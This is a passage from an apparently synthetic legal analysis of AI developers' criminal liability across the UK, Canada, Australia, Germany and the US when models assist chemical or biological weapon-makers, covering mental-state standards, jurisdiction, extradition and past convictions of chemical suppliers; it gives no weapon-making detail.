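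Sections 45 and 46 refer to offences and acts, and neither requires the helper to have a particular offender in mind. A literal reading of section 45 covers a developer that publishes a model's weights believing that at least one person among millions of users will use it to make a toxin, whereas the narrower reading of "knowingly" in the US statutes does not. English law had already accepted something similar for incitement, the older offence that Part 2 replaced. In *Invicta Plastics v Clare* (1976), a court upheld a company's conviction for inciting the readers of a motoring magazine to use an unlicensed device that detected police speed traps. The prosecution did not have to show which reader the company had in mind.

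The defence would have two good answers, because "believes" refers to what the developer actually thought, not what it ought to have thought. Very few people have ever tried to make these weapons, so a developer might honestly believe that none of its users would. It might also believe that its safeguards would stop the model from helping, though this answer is much weaker for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. A prosecutor with an internal email predicting that "someone will definitely do this" would be in a much better position than one with only a capability test. Even then, a court might hold that the sections require belief in a more definite crime than one by an unknown person at an unknown place. No ruling appears to settle the point.

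### How section 47 lowers the standard

Section 47 sets out how to prove the other offences. Making a chemical weapon is a crime only if the maker has a forbidden purpose, but under section 47(5) the helper need not believe that the maker has one. It is enough for the helper to believe that the maker will do the act and to be reckless about whether he will do it with that purpose. Recklessness is also enough for any circumstances that make the act an offence.

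Suppose a user of a hosted model is making a highly toxic chemical and the model is correcting his mistakes. The head of the company's safety team reads the conversation. She thinks he is probably a legitimate chemist but sees a real risk that he is a poisoner, and she leaves the account open. US law would not treat her as knowing that he is making a weapon, or as wilfully blind, because she thinks he is probably harmless. But she believes he will make the chemical with the model's help, and if taking the risk was unreasonable, she is reckless about his purpose. In England, that could be enough on the wording of section 47.

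This solves much of the prosecutor's problem with the general purpose criterion, but it may also cover too many people. Read literally, the rule could reach a wholesaler who sells chlorine to hundreds of firms and sees some risk that one of them intends to misuse it. A court might avoid this by insisting that section 45 still requires belief that an offence will be committed, or it might leave such sellers to rely on the reasonableness defence. Lawyers have complained about these provisions for years, and in 2013 the House of Commons Justice Committee, in *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007*, objected that the Ministry of Justice had described "trenchant criticism" from legal commentators as mere "interest".

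Three further rules affect AI companies:

- Under section 65, failing to take reasonable steps to discharge a duty can count as an act capable of assisting. If Parliament required developers to block weapons requests, a developer that did not bother could commit the offence by omission, provided that it also had the necessary belief.
- Under section 67, an act includes a course of conduct. A developer that published its weights in January and kept the download page open until June could not rely only on what it believed in January.
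- Sections 45 and 46 do not cover helping somebody to commit another Part 2 offence. If one company builds a chatbot on a second company's model and carelessly helps a poisoner, the prosecutor would have to show that the second company assisted the poisoner's crime. It would not be enough that it assisted the first company's.

### Acting reasonably

Section 50 of the Serious Crime Act gives a defence to anyone who proves that his conduct was reasonable in the circumstances he knew of or reasonably believed existed. The court must consider how serious the anticipated crime was, the purpose for which the defendant says he was acting, and any authority he claims to have had, and it may consider other factors. Unlike the terrorism defence, this one requires the defendant to persuade the jury.

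A developer's case would probably depend on this defence. The developer would say it released the model to help students, doctors and programmers, tested it first, and added the best safeguards available. The prosecutor would answer that few crimes are more serious than a mass poisoning. A court would have to weigh a small chance of a very large harm against ordinary benefits to a great many people, with no guidance in the section on how to do so.

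The defence also lets a developer argue that the same help was available elsewhere, an argument that carries little weight in the general law of complicity. If a developer showed that ten equally capable models were already free to download, a jury might well think it reasonable to publish another. The first developer to offer a new level of help would have a harder time. Keeping a suspicious account open because the customer paid well would be very difficult to defend, since closing it would have been easy and its owner was the one person the company had reason to worry about.

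The defence gives developers a reason to take care that a simple knowledge test does not, because a developer can use its own test results to show that it behaved responsibly. But the company has to make that case to a jury, after prosecutors have charged it with an offence that carries a life sentence. The Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, is an earlier safeguard in some cases. The biological act requires the Attorney General's consent to a prosecution in England and Wales, and section 54 of the Serious Crime Act extends such requirements to the offences of encouraging and assisting.

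### When is a British company guilty?

English courts used to convict a company only if the offender was its "directing mind and will". Few people below the board could meet that test, and it was almost impossible to satisfy in a large company with several layers of management. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, changed this for every kind of crime, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). A company now commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority.

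A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation, or in deciding how to run it. The heads of an AI company's research and safety teams would probably count, but a moderator probably would not. British law is therefore narrower than American law on whose knowledge counts, since a US court can attribute to a company what any employee learns at work. An English prosecutor would have to show that the moderator's report reached somebody senior. Section 250 also gives no obvious support to adding together what several people knew, because it requires a senior manager to have committed the offence.

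The new rule is otherwise strict. A good compliance programme is not a defence, although it may persuade prosecutors not to bring a case. A company can be guilty even of a crime its manager committed against its interests. Prosecutors have not yet tested how far "senior manager" extends. Parliament introduced the same definition for economic crimes in December 2023, but Osborne Clarke reports that nobody had brought a case under it by July 2026. A court would presumably judge conduct before 29 June 2026 by the old test, which helps developers that published their weights before then.

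Parliament can also make it an offence for a company to fail to prevent a crime, and this liability does not depend on senior managers. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* explains that a company can be strictly liable unless it shows that it had reasonable prevention procedures or, for bribery, adequate ones. The existing offences cover financial crime but not weapons. One that covered weapons would suit AI developers better than the present law, because liability would depend directly on whether their safeguards were good enough.

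If a company commits an offence under the Biological Weapons Act and a director's negligence contributed to it, section 3 makes the director guilty too. Negligence alone is not enough, because the company must first be guilty.

### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia followed the chemical convention much more closely than Britain did. Section 6 of Canada's Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act forbids a person to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits states from doing. Section 12 of Australia's Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994 uses nearly the same words, with "another person" in place of "anyone". Both cover help to a lone individual, as section 229 does in the United States.

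Canada's section does not mention a state of mind. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978) that for a true crime, as opposed to a regulatory breach, the prosecution must prove a guilty mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, even if the statute does not mention one. A prosecutor could therefore argue that recklessness is enough. The defence would point to the general rule in Canada's Criminal Code, which makes a helper guilty only if he acts "for the purpose of aiding" the offender, and argue that Parliament cannot have meant to convict reckless helpers of such a serious crime. The prosecutor would reply that Parliament left those words out of the chemical weapons act.

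Australian law requires only recklessness, at least about the facts that make the help criminal, such as the recipient's plan to make a weapon. Under the federal Criminal Code, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it when doing so is unjustifiable in the circumstances known to them. A developer can be aware of a substantial risk that one of its users is making a weapon without knowing which one. Its lawyers would reply that the risk was small, or that the model's benefits and safeguards justified it, and the Code leaves justification to the jury. They could also argue that the assistance has to be intentional, so the company must at least have meant to help somebody with a weapon. If a court agreed, most of the difference from American law would disappear.

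Canada and Australia can both convict companies. In Canada, the prosecutor must show that a senior officer, intending at least partly to benefit the company, took part in the crime within the scope of their authority, directed others to commit it, or knew about it and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Under a more unusual Australian rule, a company can be at fault because its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. An AI company that fired staff who raised concerns about weapons might be at fault under that rule even if no director had approved any particular act.

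### Germany's ban on promoting weapons

Germany's offence has the least demanding mental element among these countries' offences. Parliament added it to the War Weapons Control Act in 1990, after German firms had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Section 18 prohibits developing, making, trading in, acquiring or otherwise controlling biological and chemical weapons. It also prohibits inducing others to do any of this, and promoting it ("fördern", which means to further or advance something).

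Under Section 20, anyone who intentionally makes or promotes such a weapon faces at least two years in prison, or between three months and five years in less serious cases. Anyone who promotes one "leichtfertig", meaning with gross carelessness, faces up to three years in prison or a fine. Gross carelessness means ignoring a danger that should have been obvious to anybody in the same position.

Promoting covers much the same help as aiding, but under the general criminal code an aider must act intentionally and receives a reduced sentence. Parliament made promotion a separate offence, which removed the reduction and allowed courts to punish carelessness. A German prosecutor could therefore try to convict an AI executive who never believed that anybody would misuse the model, by arguing that the danger was obvious. For example, a company's own tests might show that its model gave novices a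 great deal of help with toxins, and its managers might publish the weights the next day without reading the results. If someone then used the model to make a toxin, the managers could fairly be called "leichtfertig".

The prosecutor would still face obstacles. The drafters had in mind exporters of equipment, whose customers were few and easy to investigate. A court might hold that releasing a general-purpose product with reasonable safeguards is a risk society permits, which German law does not treat as a crime even if somebody gets hurt. The German constitution also requires criminal laws to be definite, so a judge might hesitate to stretch "promote" to cover anything that makes chemistry easier to learn. Evidence that the model helped would matter too, and the laboratory trials have not yet shown a clear effect.

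Courts have used section 20 against people who made weapons themselves. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced a man who had produced ricin in his Cologne flat to ten years in prison. There appears to be no case against a careless promoter who supplied only information.

The nearest German debate was about scientists whose research others might misuse. After researchers in the Netherlands and the United States made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets in 2011, the German government asked the German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, to consider such research. In 2014 the council recommended a new statute and a national commission to vet the riskiest projects, so it presumably did not think that the War Weapons Control Act already dealt with the problem. The act does not, partly because its list of weapons excludes substances and organisms that serve civil purposes or scientific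 research. A virus in a flu laboratory is therefore normally not a weapon, and publishing a paper about it does not promote one. The exclusion would not help an AI developer whose user was making a toxin for an attack, because it depends on the toxin's purpose.

### A German study of AI providers

No published analysis appears to apply section 20 to AI models in any detail. The closest is *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), which considers who is guilty under German law when a user generates child abuse images. Two computer scientists designed the scenarios. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed them separately, then met to resolve their disagreements. In the basic scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model that its developer trained with up-to-date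 safeguards. The other scenarios change one feature at a time, such as the safeguards or how the developer released the model.

The user is the main offender in each case, and the people responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding him. German law requires at least conditional intent, meaning that they thought the crime possible and accepted it. Somebody who saw the risk but seriously trusted that nothing would happen is only negligent, and negligence is not enough for these image offences. (Dutch courts also convict people who knowingly accept a considerable chance of a crime.)

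Mojica-Hanke and colleagues treat safeguards as the main evidence of what risk a provider accepted. If state-of-the-art moderation reduces the risk to a tolerable level, a conviction for aiding is unlikely. If the moderation is missing or out of date, a court may conclude that the provider accepted the risk. The safeguards must be up to date when the user gets access. Access occurs at every request for a hosted model and at download for a downloadable one, which may be years after publication. A developer that leaves an old model on its website could therefore become more likely to be convicted as the model's safeguards go out of date.

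Terms of use that forbid the crime do not protect the provider, and a prosecutor may use them to prove that the provider foresaw the danger. Technical expertise can also count against a provider, since an expert can less easily claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model. If a second company modifies the model, liability moves mainly to that company, because the original developer is further from the crime.

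Most of this reasoning comes from the general law of aiding, so it should also apply to weapons. The argument from terms of use seems weak in both settings, because nearly every company forbids illegal use, and a ban shows only that the company's lawyers could imagine the crime. German courts also have a rule for everyday business services that helps developers more. If the provider knows that the customer's only aim is a crime, ordinary service becomes aiding. If he merely thinks a crime possible, he is normally not guilty unless the risk is so high that he effectively sides with a customer plainly inclined to commit it. It is difficult to see how a developer could side with an anonymous user in this way, but it could easily do so with a user whose conversations its staff had read.

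A developer's liability for weapons offences may be narrower than for image offences in some respects and broader in another. An image model produces the illegal picture itself, which completes the crime. A chatbot gives advice, and the user still has to obtain materials and do the work, so its contribution is more remote and there may never be a crime to aid. An illegal picture is also usually recognisable as one, whereas a chemistry answer may be lawful in another user's hands. But a provider who was merely careless cannot be guilty of aiding the image offences, while section 20 punishes gross carelessness in promoting a weapon. A developer that honestly trusted its weak safeguards might therefore be convicted only in the weapons case.

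The study gives one precedent for how such a case might go. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because users could reach child abuse images through its internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but legislation did not clarify providers' legal position until 2007. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal proceedings against a provider of generative AI.

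German prosecutors have to charge individuals, because German criminal law does not treat companies as capable of guilt. According to the study, the company's legal representative would be liable and its employees would not. That seems too generous to employees, since anyone who intentionally helps with a crime can be liable as an aider, including an engineer who knows exactly what a user is doing. The authorities can still impose a regulatory fine on the company if a manager commits a crime in the course of the business or fails to supervise staff who do. The fine may run to millions of euros and can be increased to remove the company's profit.

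### The countries compared

The table covers the offences most likely to apply to a developer that helped a weapon-maker without wanting to.

| Country and law | Conduct | Mental state | Can a company be guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, sections 175(a) and 229(a)(2) | Assisting a state or organisation with a biological weapon, or anyone with a chemical weapon | Knowledge, probably of a particular user's plan | Yes, through any employee acting within the job and partly for the company's benefit |
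| England, Wales and Northern Ireland, Serious Crime Act, sections 45 and 46 | Any act capable of assisting, even if no crime follows | Belief that a crime will happen and that the act will help; recklessness about the user's purpose may be enough | Yes, through a senior manager |
| United Kingdom, Terrorism Act, section 54 | Instruction in making or using the weapons, including to the public | None stated, but a wholly non-terrorist purpose is a defence | Yes, through a senior manager |
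| Canada, chemical weapons act | Assisting anyone "in any way" | None stated; intent or knowledge, and arguably recklessness | Yes, through a senior officer |
| Australia, chemical weapons act | Assisting another person "in any way" | Recklessness is enough for at least the recipient's plan | Yes, including through its corporate culture |
| Germany, War Weapons Control Act, section 20 | Promoting the making or acquisition of either kind of weapon | Intent, or gross carelessness with a lower penalty | No, but the authorities can fine it |

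## Does the law apply when the developer and the weapon-maker are in different countries?

Germany punishes gross carelessness, but that matters to a developer in California only if German law applies to what the developer did there. People anywhere can use a hosted model or download published weights, so the developer, the weapon-maker and the victims may live in three different countries. Several countries could probably claim that their criminal law covers the case, but far fewer could put the developer on trial.

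### The grounds for punishing

International law lets a state punish crimes on a few grounds. The least controversial is territory. A state may punish what people do inside its borders, and usually also conduct abroad that causes harm inside them. It may punish its own nationals for what they do elsewhere. Many states claim jurisdiction over some crimes, mostly terrorism and serious violence, because the victim was one of their nationals. A state may also punish acts abroad that threaten the state itself, such as attacks on its embassies. If a Frenchman releases chlorine in a Rome railway station and injures a Canadian, Italy can prosecute because the attack happened there, France can because he is French, and Canada might claim the case because the victim is Canadian.

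These grounds permit a prosecution, but a court still needs a statute that covers the conduct. Some treaties go further and require the United States to legislate for conduct abroad, according to Open Casebook's *Jurisdiction*, a chapter for law students. American courts presume that a federal law applies only at home unless Congress clearly provides otherwise (Congressional Research Service, *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law*, 2016). A prosecution for conduct abroad must also respect the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *The Extraterritorial Application of Federal Criminal Statutes*, O'Sullivan (2018) therefore first considers where a cross-border crime took place, and turns to these limits only if it took place abroad.

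### What Congress provided

Section 175 of the U.S. Code applies abroad to any offence under the section "committed by or against a national of the United States". Section 229(c) covers chemical weapons and lists four grounds:

- The conduct takes place in the United States.
- A US national commits it abroad.
- Somebody commits it against a US national who is abroad.
- Somebody commits it against property that the US government owns, leases or uses, anywhere in the world.

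An archived edition of the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual* cites the 1995 poison gas attack on the Tokyo subway as an example of the terrorism that concerned prosecutors. Section 229 would apply to a similar attack today if it injured an American, even if a Japanese cult had made the gas in Japan.

Neither section 175 nor section 229 applies merely because the offender is later in the United States. Some other federal statutes do apply on that ground. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions involving nuclear materials* covers a defendant who is later "found in the United States", and the War Crimes Act has a similar rule. A foreign executive whose model had helped to poison people in Lyon could therefore visit New York without risking arrest under section 175 or 229, provided that no victim was American.

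If one of the victims was American, the prosecutor would still have to connect the developer's offence to her. The poisoning was plainly "against" her, but the developer might have finished helping before the poisoner chose a victim. The smallpox offence in section 175c avoids this problem because it expressly covers anyone who aids a person over whom the United States has jurisdiction. Section 229 has no such words. A prosecutor could instead charge the developer with aiding and abetting the poisoning, if there was evidence of intent. In *United States v. Ali* (2013), a case about a negotiator for Somali pirates, a federal appeals court said that aiding and abetting generally reaches as far abroad as the main offence. But in *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), another appeals court refused to let prosecutors use accomplice liability against a foreigner whom Congress had left out of a foreign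 bribery statute.

It is also unclear whether sections 175 and 229 cover failed plots against Americans abroad. The nuclear terrorism offence in the U.S. Code covers attacks abroad with "a victim or an intended victim" who is American. Sections 175 and 229 refer to offences "against" a U.S. national but do not mention intended victims, so a defence lawyer could argue that an attack police stopped was not "against" anyone.

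### Can a company be a US national?

Both weapons chapters use immigration law's definition of a US national, which is a citizen, or a person who is not a citizen but "owes permanent allegiance to the United States". American Samoans are the usual example of non-citizen nationals. A prosecutor could argue that the definition includes companies, because the immigration statute defines "person" to include organisations, and "organization" to include corporations. A company could object that its allegiance is not permanent because it can reincorporate elsewhere at any time, but the statute treats a relationship as permanent even if it may eventually end.

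A company is probably not a "national" under these statutes. When Congress wants to cover companies in such provisions, it usually names them. The nuclear materials statute lists "a United States corporation or other legal entity" separately from a national, and a U.S. Code provision on international claims defines "national" to include corporations. Stronger evidence comes from a 1996 act in which Congress added the definition of "national" to the biological weapons chapter and added American corporations to the nuclear materials statute. Congress evidently did not think the word already covered them. No court appears to have decided the question under section 175 or 229.

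The difference in countries matters only when the offence happens entirely abroad. Suppose a Delaware company has a Paris office where French staff knowingly help a French poisoner. If the company is not a US national, the American statutes probably do not cover it. If an American employee had helped instead, prosecutors could charge her and argue that the company is liable for an offence that a US national committed in the course of her work.

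### Releases from the United States

A company that releases a model from California does not need to be a U.S. national for the statutes to apply, because its conduct takes place in the United States. The assistance clauses punish the act of helping, which happens where the developer publishes the weights or runs the service. The Supreme Court took this approach in *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005). The defendants had ordered liquor by telephone inside the United States and smuggled it into Canada to avoid Canadian taxes. Canada was the victim, but the Court held that the fraud was complete once they carried out their scheme in the United States.

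Training a model in the United States is a weaker connection than releasing it there. If a company trained a model in Texas and its subsidiary published the weights from Singapore, a prosecutor would argue that the assistance began in Texas. The defence could reply that section 229(c) covers conduct that takes place in the United States, without adding "in whole or in part" as the War Crimes Act does. But the decision to publish would probably involve managers in the United States, and American managers could be liable wherever they were.

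The weapon-maker's location can still make it harder to prosecute the developer. Section 229(a)(2) makes it a crime to help a person "to violate paragraph (1)", but none of the four grounds for jurisdiction in section 229(c) covers a Frenchman who gasses other French people in Lyon. The defence would argue that he has not violated an American law, so nobody can have helped him violate one. The prosecutor would answer that subsection (a) makes the conduct unlawful for "any person", and that subsection (c) only determines which cases American courts may hear. The prosecutor's reading fits the structure of the section better. The problem is smaller under section 175(a), which expressly covers help to "a foreign state".

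US law has a gap when a company helps a lone foreigner make a toxin abroad. Suppose a company in California knowingly helps a man in Lyon make one to kill his French neighbour. The assistance clause in section 175(a) does not cover help to an individual. Aiding and abetting requires a federal offence, and he has probably not committed one, because neither he nor his neighbour is American. Section 2339A, on material support, has the same problem because the support must be for "a violation" of a listed statute. The U.S. Code's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats* more broadly criminalises supporting the weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power", with a maximum of 20 years, but that term covers only designated terrorist organisations and state sponsors of terrorism. Britain dealt with much the same gap in section 50 of its Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security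 Act 2001.

The position is different if a foreign developer's model helps somebody in the United States, such as a Chinese company's hosted model that coaches a poisoner in Ohio. Section 229 clearly covers the poisoner, and a prosecutor would argue that the company's assistance took place where he received it. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court allowed a state to punish acts outside its borders that were "intended to produce and producing detrimental effects within it". A developer that knew about the poisoner but did not want him to succeed would argue that it did not intend those effects.

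### Overseas reach elsewhere

**United Kingdom.** The biological and chemical weapons acts apply to anyone in the UK, and abroad to British nationals and companies incorporated in the UK, so they avoid the American uncertainty about companies. Section 50 of the 2001 act, on helping foreigners, follows the same rule. The Terrorism Act 2006 extended the weapons training offence further, to instruction given by anyone anywhere in the world.

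The Serious Crime Act also applies to helpers anywhere in the world if they believe that the crime might take place at least partly in England or Wales. An engineer in San Francisco could be guilty under English law if she helped a user she believed was going to make a toxin and thought he might be doing it in Leeds. She would have to believe that he would commit the crime, but it is enough that she thinks he might do it in England or Wales. The act also covers help given in England for most weapons crimes committed abroad.

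Germany's War Weapons Control Act applies its promotion offence to Germans anywhere, whatever the local law provides. A German engineer who carelessly promotes a chemical weapon from an office in California could therefore be guilty in Germany. For foreigners, jurisdiction generally depends on where the offender acted or where the result required by the offence occurred. Publishing something that Germans can download does not necessarily count as acting in Germany. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that German law did not cover a man who had uploaded Nazi symbols from the Czech Republic. A weapon made in Hamburg would be a much more tangible result, and a prosecutor would rely on it.

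In *Libman v. The Queen* (1985), salesmen in Toronto had telephoned Americans to sell them worthless mining shares. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Canada could try the case because the fraud had a "real and substantial link" to the country. A company that released a model from Toronto would easily meet that test, and one that knowingly coached a user in Toronto from abroad might. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires Canada to apply the convention's prohibitions to Canadian citizens abroad.

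Australia has the same treaty duty, and its courts have taken a similar approach to Canada's for crimes that cross a border. In *Lipohar v The Queen* (1999), the High Court allowed South Australia to try men who had plotted elsewhere to defraud a state-owned company, because the plot had a real connection with the state.

### An example with three countries

Suppose a company in California publishes a model's weights. A German chemist in Hamburg downloads them, uses the model to make a chemical weapon, and releases it in London, where several people die. Police then find an email in which one of the company's engineers wrote, before the weights were published, that "someone will definitely do this".

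Britain can try the chemist because he attacked people on its territory. Germany can try him because he is German and made the weapon in Hamburg. The United States could also claim jurisdiction if one of the dead was American. If he returns to Germany before anyone arrests him, he will probably stand trial there, because the German constitution forbids the extradition of German citizens to countries outside the European Union.

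All three countries could also try to prosecute the engineer. The United States has the clearest claim to jurisdiction, since she acted there, but probably the weakest case, since she did not know about the chemist when the company published the weights. An English prosecutor would use her email to show the belief that the Serious Crime Act requires, and would argue that a worldwide release might lead to a crime in England. A German prosecutor would charge grossly careless promotion, arguing that its result occurred in Hamburg. The English and German cases are therefore stronger on her state of mind, but harder to bring because she is in California.

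To bring a US-based developer to trial in London, Britain would have to ask the United States to extradite her. Under their 2003 treaty, the conduct must be a crime in both countries, though not necessarily under the same name, and punishable by at least a year in prison. Britain would also have to supply evidence that gives a reasonable basis to believe she committed it. If an American judge decided that predicting misuse by some unknown person was not a crime in the United States, the request would probably fail. A German request based only on carelessness would face the same objection and probably fare worse. The lower British and German standards may therefore be of little use while she stays at home. They would matter more if she travelled to Germany, for example, because the police there could arrest her without asking an American court.

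No country can extradite a company. Britain could prosecute an American developer in its absence, but an American court would be unlikely to enforce the fine. Chief Justice Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825), "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". The developer would be at greater risk if it had an office and customers in London.

Evidence may be the larger obstacle. The police would have to show that the chemist used this model and that it helped him, and because he ran it on his own computer, they would need the computer itself. They would also need the company's emails and test results, which are in California. The Congressional Research Service explains that investigators need at least the acquiescence of the country where they want to work. A 2019 agreement lets British police demand some users' data directly from American technology companies, but it does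 not let them target people in the United States. To get the engineer's emails, they would have to rely on American prosecutors, whose government might be reluctant to help put a leading AI company on trial abroad.

If the company had offered the model only through hosted access, its servers would probably hold the chemist's conversations. The records might show that an employee had read them and left the account open. The employee's conduct would probably be a crime in the United States as well, which would remove the main legal objection to extradition.

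Treaties give governments some reason to cooperate. The Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997 covers attacks on public places with toxic chemicals and germs as well as explosives. It obliges members to extradite suspects, including accomplices, or submit the case to their own prosecutors. But it covers accomplices only if their help was intentional, so it would do little about a developer that had merely been careless.

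More than one country could try the engineer in turn. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the US Supreme Court confirmed that a trial by one sovereign does not prevent another from trying the same conduct, so an acquittal in London would not protect her in California. An American acquittal would give her more protection from a British trial, because the 2003 US-UK extradition treaty bars the United States from extraditing someone it has already tried for the same offence.

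## When have suppliers of dual-use chemicals been convicted?

Suppliers have sometimes been convicted in cases that spanned several countries. In the 1980s Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, bought a chemical in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq, which used it to make mustard gas. A court in The Hague sent him to prison for the sales. In 1946 a British military court convicted two German pesticide dealers of supplying the gas used at Auschwitz, and in 2019 a Belgian court punished three firms over solvent shipped to Syria.

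These cases show what evidence has persuaded judges that a dealer in ordinary goods knew about a customer's crime. They do not settle what the statutes implementing the weapons conventions mean, because none of the courts applied one.

### Zyklon B

Bruno Tesch ran Tesch and Stabenow, a Hamburg pest control firm. It supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide that gives off prussic acid gas, and taught customers how to fumigate with it. The German army and the SS used Zyklon B against lice, and the SS also used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz and other camps. In March 1946 the British tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn.

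The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947) reproduces the charge, which was that the accused had supplied gas for killing Allied prisoners "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". The prosecutor had to prove that they knew this, but not that any of them wanted the prisoners dead.

The best evidence against Tesch came from his own firm's staff. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, testified that in 1942 he had read a report Tesch dictated after a business trip. According to the report, army leaders had told Tesch that they planned to kill Jews with prussic acid, and Tesch had suggested doing it the way his firm killed vermin and agreed to train SS men. Sehm had copied down the details but burnt his note the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer remembered a report that mentioned using Zyklon B on people. Another said that Tesch had told her about the gassings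 and seemed as horrified as she was. If she was right, his horror did not help him, because he knew about the gassings and kept filling the orders.

Tesch denied everything, and his lawyer argued that selling a material with legitimate uses was not a war crime. Weinbacher's lawyer added that killing people took much less gas than killing insects, so the orders from Auschwitz, which reached nearly two tons a month in early 1944, need not have looked suspicious.

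No witness or document showed directly that Weinbacher knew. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said the case against him rested on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm". Weinbacher ran the business while Tesch travelled for up to 200 days a year, and he earned a commission on its profits. The court convicted both men, and the British hanged them.

The court acquitted Drosihn. He had checked delousing chambers in two concentration camps and visited a third, and said he had told Tesch of seeing things there "contrary to human dignity". But he had no part in sales. The judge advocate asked whether there was any evidence that he could have influenced or prevented the deliveries, and advised that if he could not, no amount of knowledge would make him guilty. The Commission's report gives no reasons for the verdicts, but his lack of influence over the deliveries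 is the most likely explanation for his acquittal.

### Mustard gas for Iraq

Thiodiglycol is used in the textile industry and is a precursor of mustard gas. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), Van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of it through companies in several countries and was Iraq's only supplier of the chemical after 1984. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranians and its own Kurdish population, including at Halabja in March 1988, where a chemical attack killed thousands of civilians.

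The chemical convention did not exist when he made these sales, and Disarmament Insight's *War crimes* (2009) notes that Dutch law did not require a special export licence for thiodiglycol until 1985. Prosecutors therefore charged him with aiding genocide against the Kurds or, failing that, aiding war crimes against them. They also charged him with aiding war crimes in Iran. He had done the business almost entirely abroad, but Dutch courts had universal jurisdiction over war crimes, so the case needed no other link to the Netherlands.

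Dutch law requires an accomplice to intend both his help and the main offender's crime. The Dutch supreme court, the Hoge Raad (2009), confirmed that conditional intent toward the crime is enough. A person has conditional intent if he knowingly accepts a considerable chance that something will happen, even if he would prefer it not to. This standard is lower than knowledge in American law, because he need not be sure it will happen, but higher than gross carelessness in German law, because he must be aware of the danger.

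The appeal court found that Van Anraat actually knew, so the judges did not need the lower standard. A Japanese trading partner testified that manufacturers had warned them both, from the first negotiations in 1984, that the chemicals could be made into poison gas. When the partner suggested a "necessary lie" about the goods, Van Anraat proposed calling them a fuel additive and giving Trieste as the final destination. He visited the head of the plant that made the gas, and a witness said Van Anraat knew the buyer named on the paperwork was a cover. An expert testified that Iraq had no factory that could have used such quantities for textiles. In May 1988, two months after Halabja, Van Anraat was still trying to ship ten more containers.

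The defence argued that there had been no considerable chance of attacks on the places named in the charges, and that Iraq might only have been storing the gas. The court answered that he did not have to know about Halabja in advance, because a man who helps to make mustard gas for a country at war knows that "in the ordinary course of events" its army will use it.

Conditional intent mattered more in the later case of Guus Kouwenhoven, a Dutch businessman who had supplied arms and men to Charles Taylor's regime in Liberia. The appeal court held that he had "knowingly and intentionally exposed himself to the substantial chance" of war crimes (quoted in *Are Dutch government officials complicit in war crimes committed by Israel*).

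The genocide charge against Van Anraat failed because genocide requires an aim to destroy a group, and nobody proved that he knew the regime had that aim. The appeal court noted that some international tribunals require an accomplice to know of the genocidal intent, while Dutch law might accept conditional intent. It did not choose between these standards because the evidence did not meet even the lower one, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The war crimes charge did not depend on the regime's aim, because using mustard gas in the war was itself a crime, and he knew that Iraq would use it. A supplier can therefore be convicted as an accomplice to one crime and acquitted of a more serious one that the same help made possible, depending on what he knew.

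The trial court sentenced the Dutch supplier Frans van Anraat to 15 years in December 2005. The appeal court raised this to 17 years. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn’t Genocide* (2007) quotes the appeal court as saying that he was "driven by naked greed". The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2009 but cut the sentence by six months because the proceedings had lasted too long. Civil courts later ordered him to compensate victims.

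### Isopropanol for Syria

Isopropanol, or rubbing alcohol, is used in disinfectants and paint products and is also a precursor of the nerve agent sarin. Since September 2013, exporters in the European Union have needed a licence to send it to Syria in high concentrations. Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018) reported that Belgian customs had taken three Flemish companies to court for exporting it there without a licence. The shipments to Syria and Lebanon between 2014 and 2016 totalled 168 tonnes, of which 96 went to Syria.

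The customs authorities did not accuse anyone of helping to make a chemical weapon. A finance ministry spokeswoman quoted in The New Arab's *Belgian firms face prosecution over chemical exports Syria* described the charge as making a false customs declaration, while Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's note on the verdict, calls it a breach of the EU's sanctions on Syria. Both probably refer to the same conduct, since a minister told the Belgian parliament that the declarations had falsely indicated that the goods needed no licence.

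The companies said they had not known about the 2013 rule, that customs officials had known about the shipments, and that their buyers were private makers of paint and varnish. In February 2019 the court in Antwerp convicted them anyway. It suspended most of the fines, leaving AAE Chemie Trading, the supplier, and Danmar Logistics with €50,000 each to pay and Anex Customs with €100,000. The manager of AAE received a four-month suspended sentence, and a manager of the other two firms received 12 months in prison.

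To prove a weapons offence, the prosecution would have had to show what the Syrian buyers did with the solvent and what the Belgians knew about it. For the customs offence, it mainly needed the shipping documents. A similar offence would suit a prosecutor who could not prove what an AI developer knew about its users, but only if a licensing rule covered the model.

### What the convictions had in common

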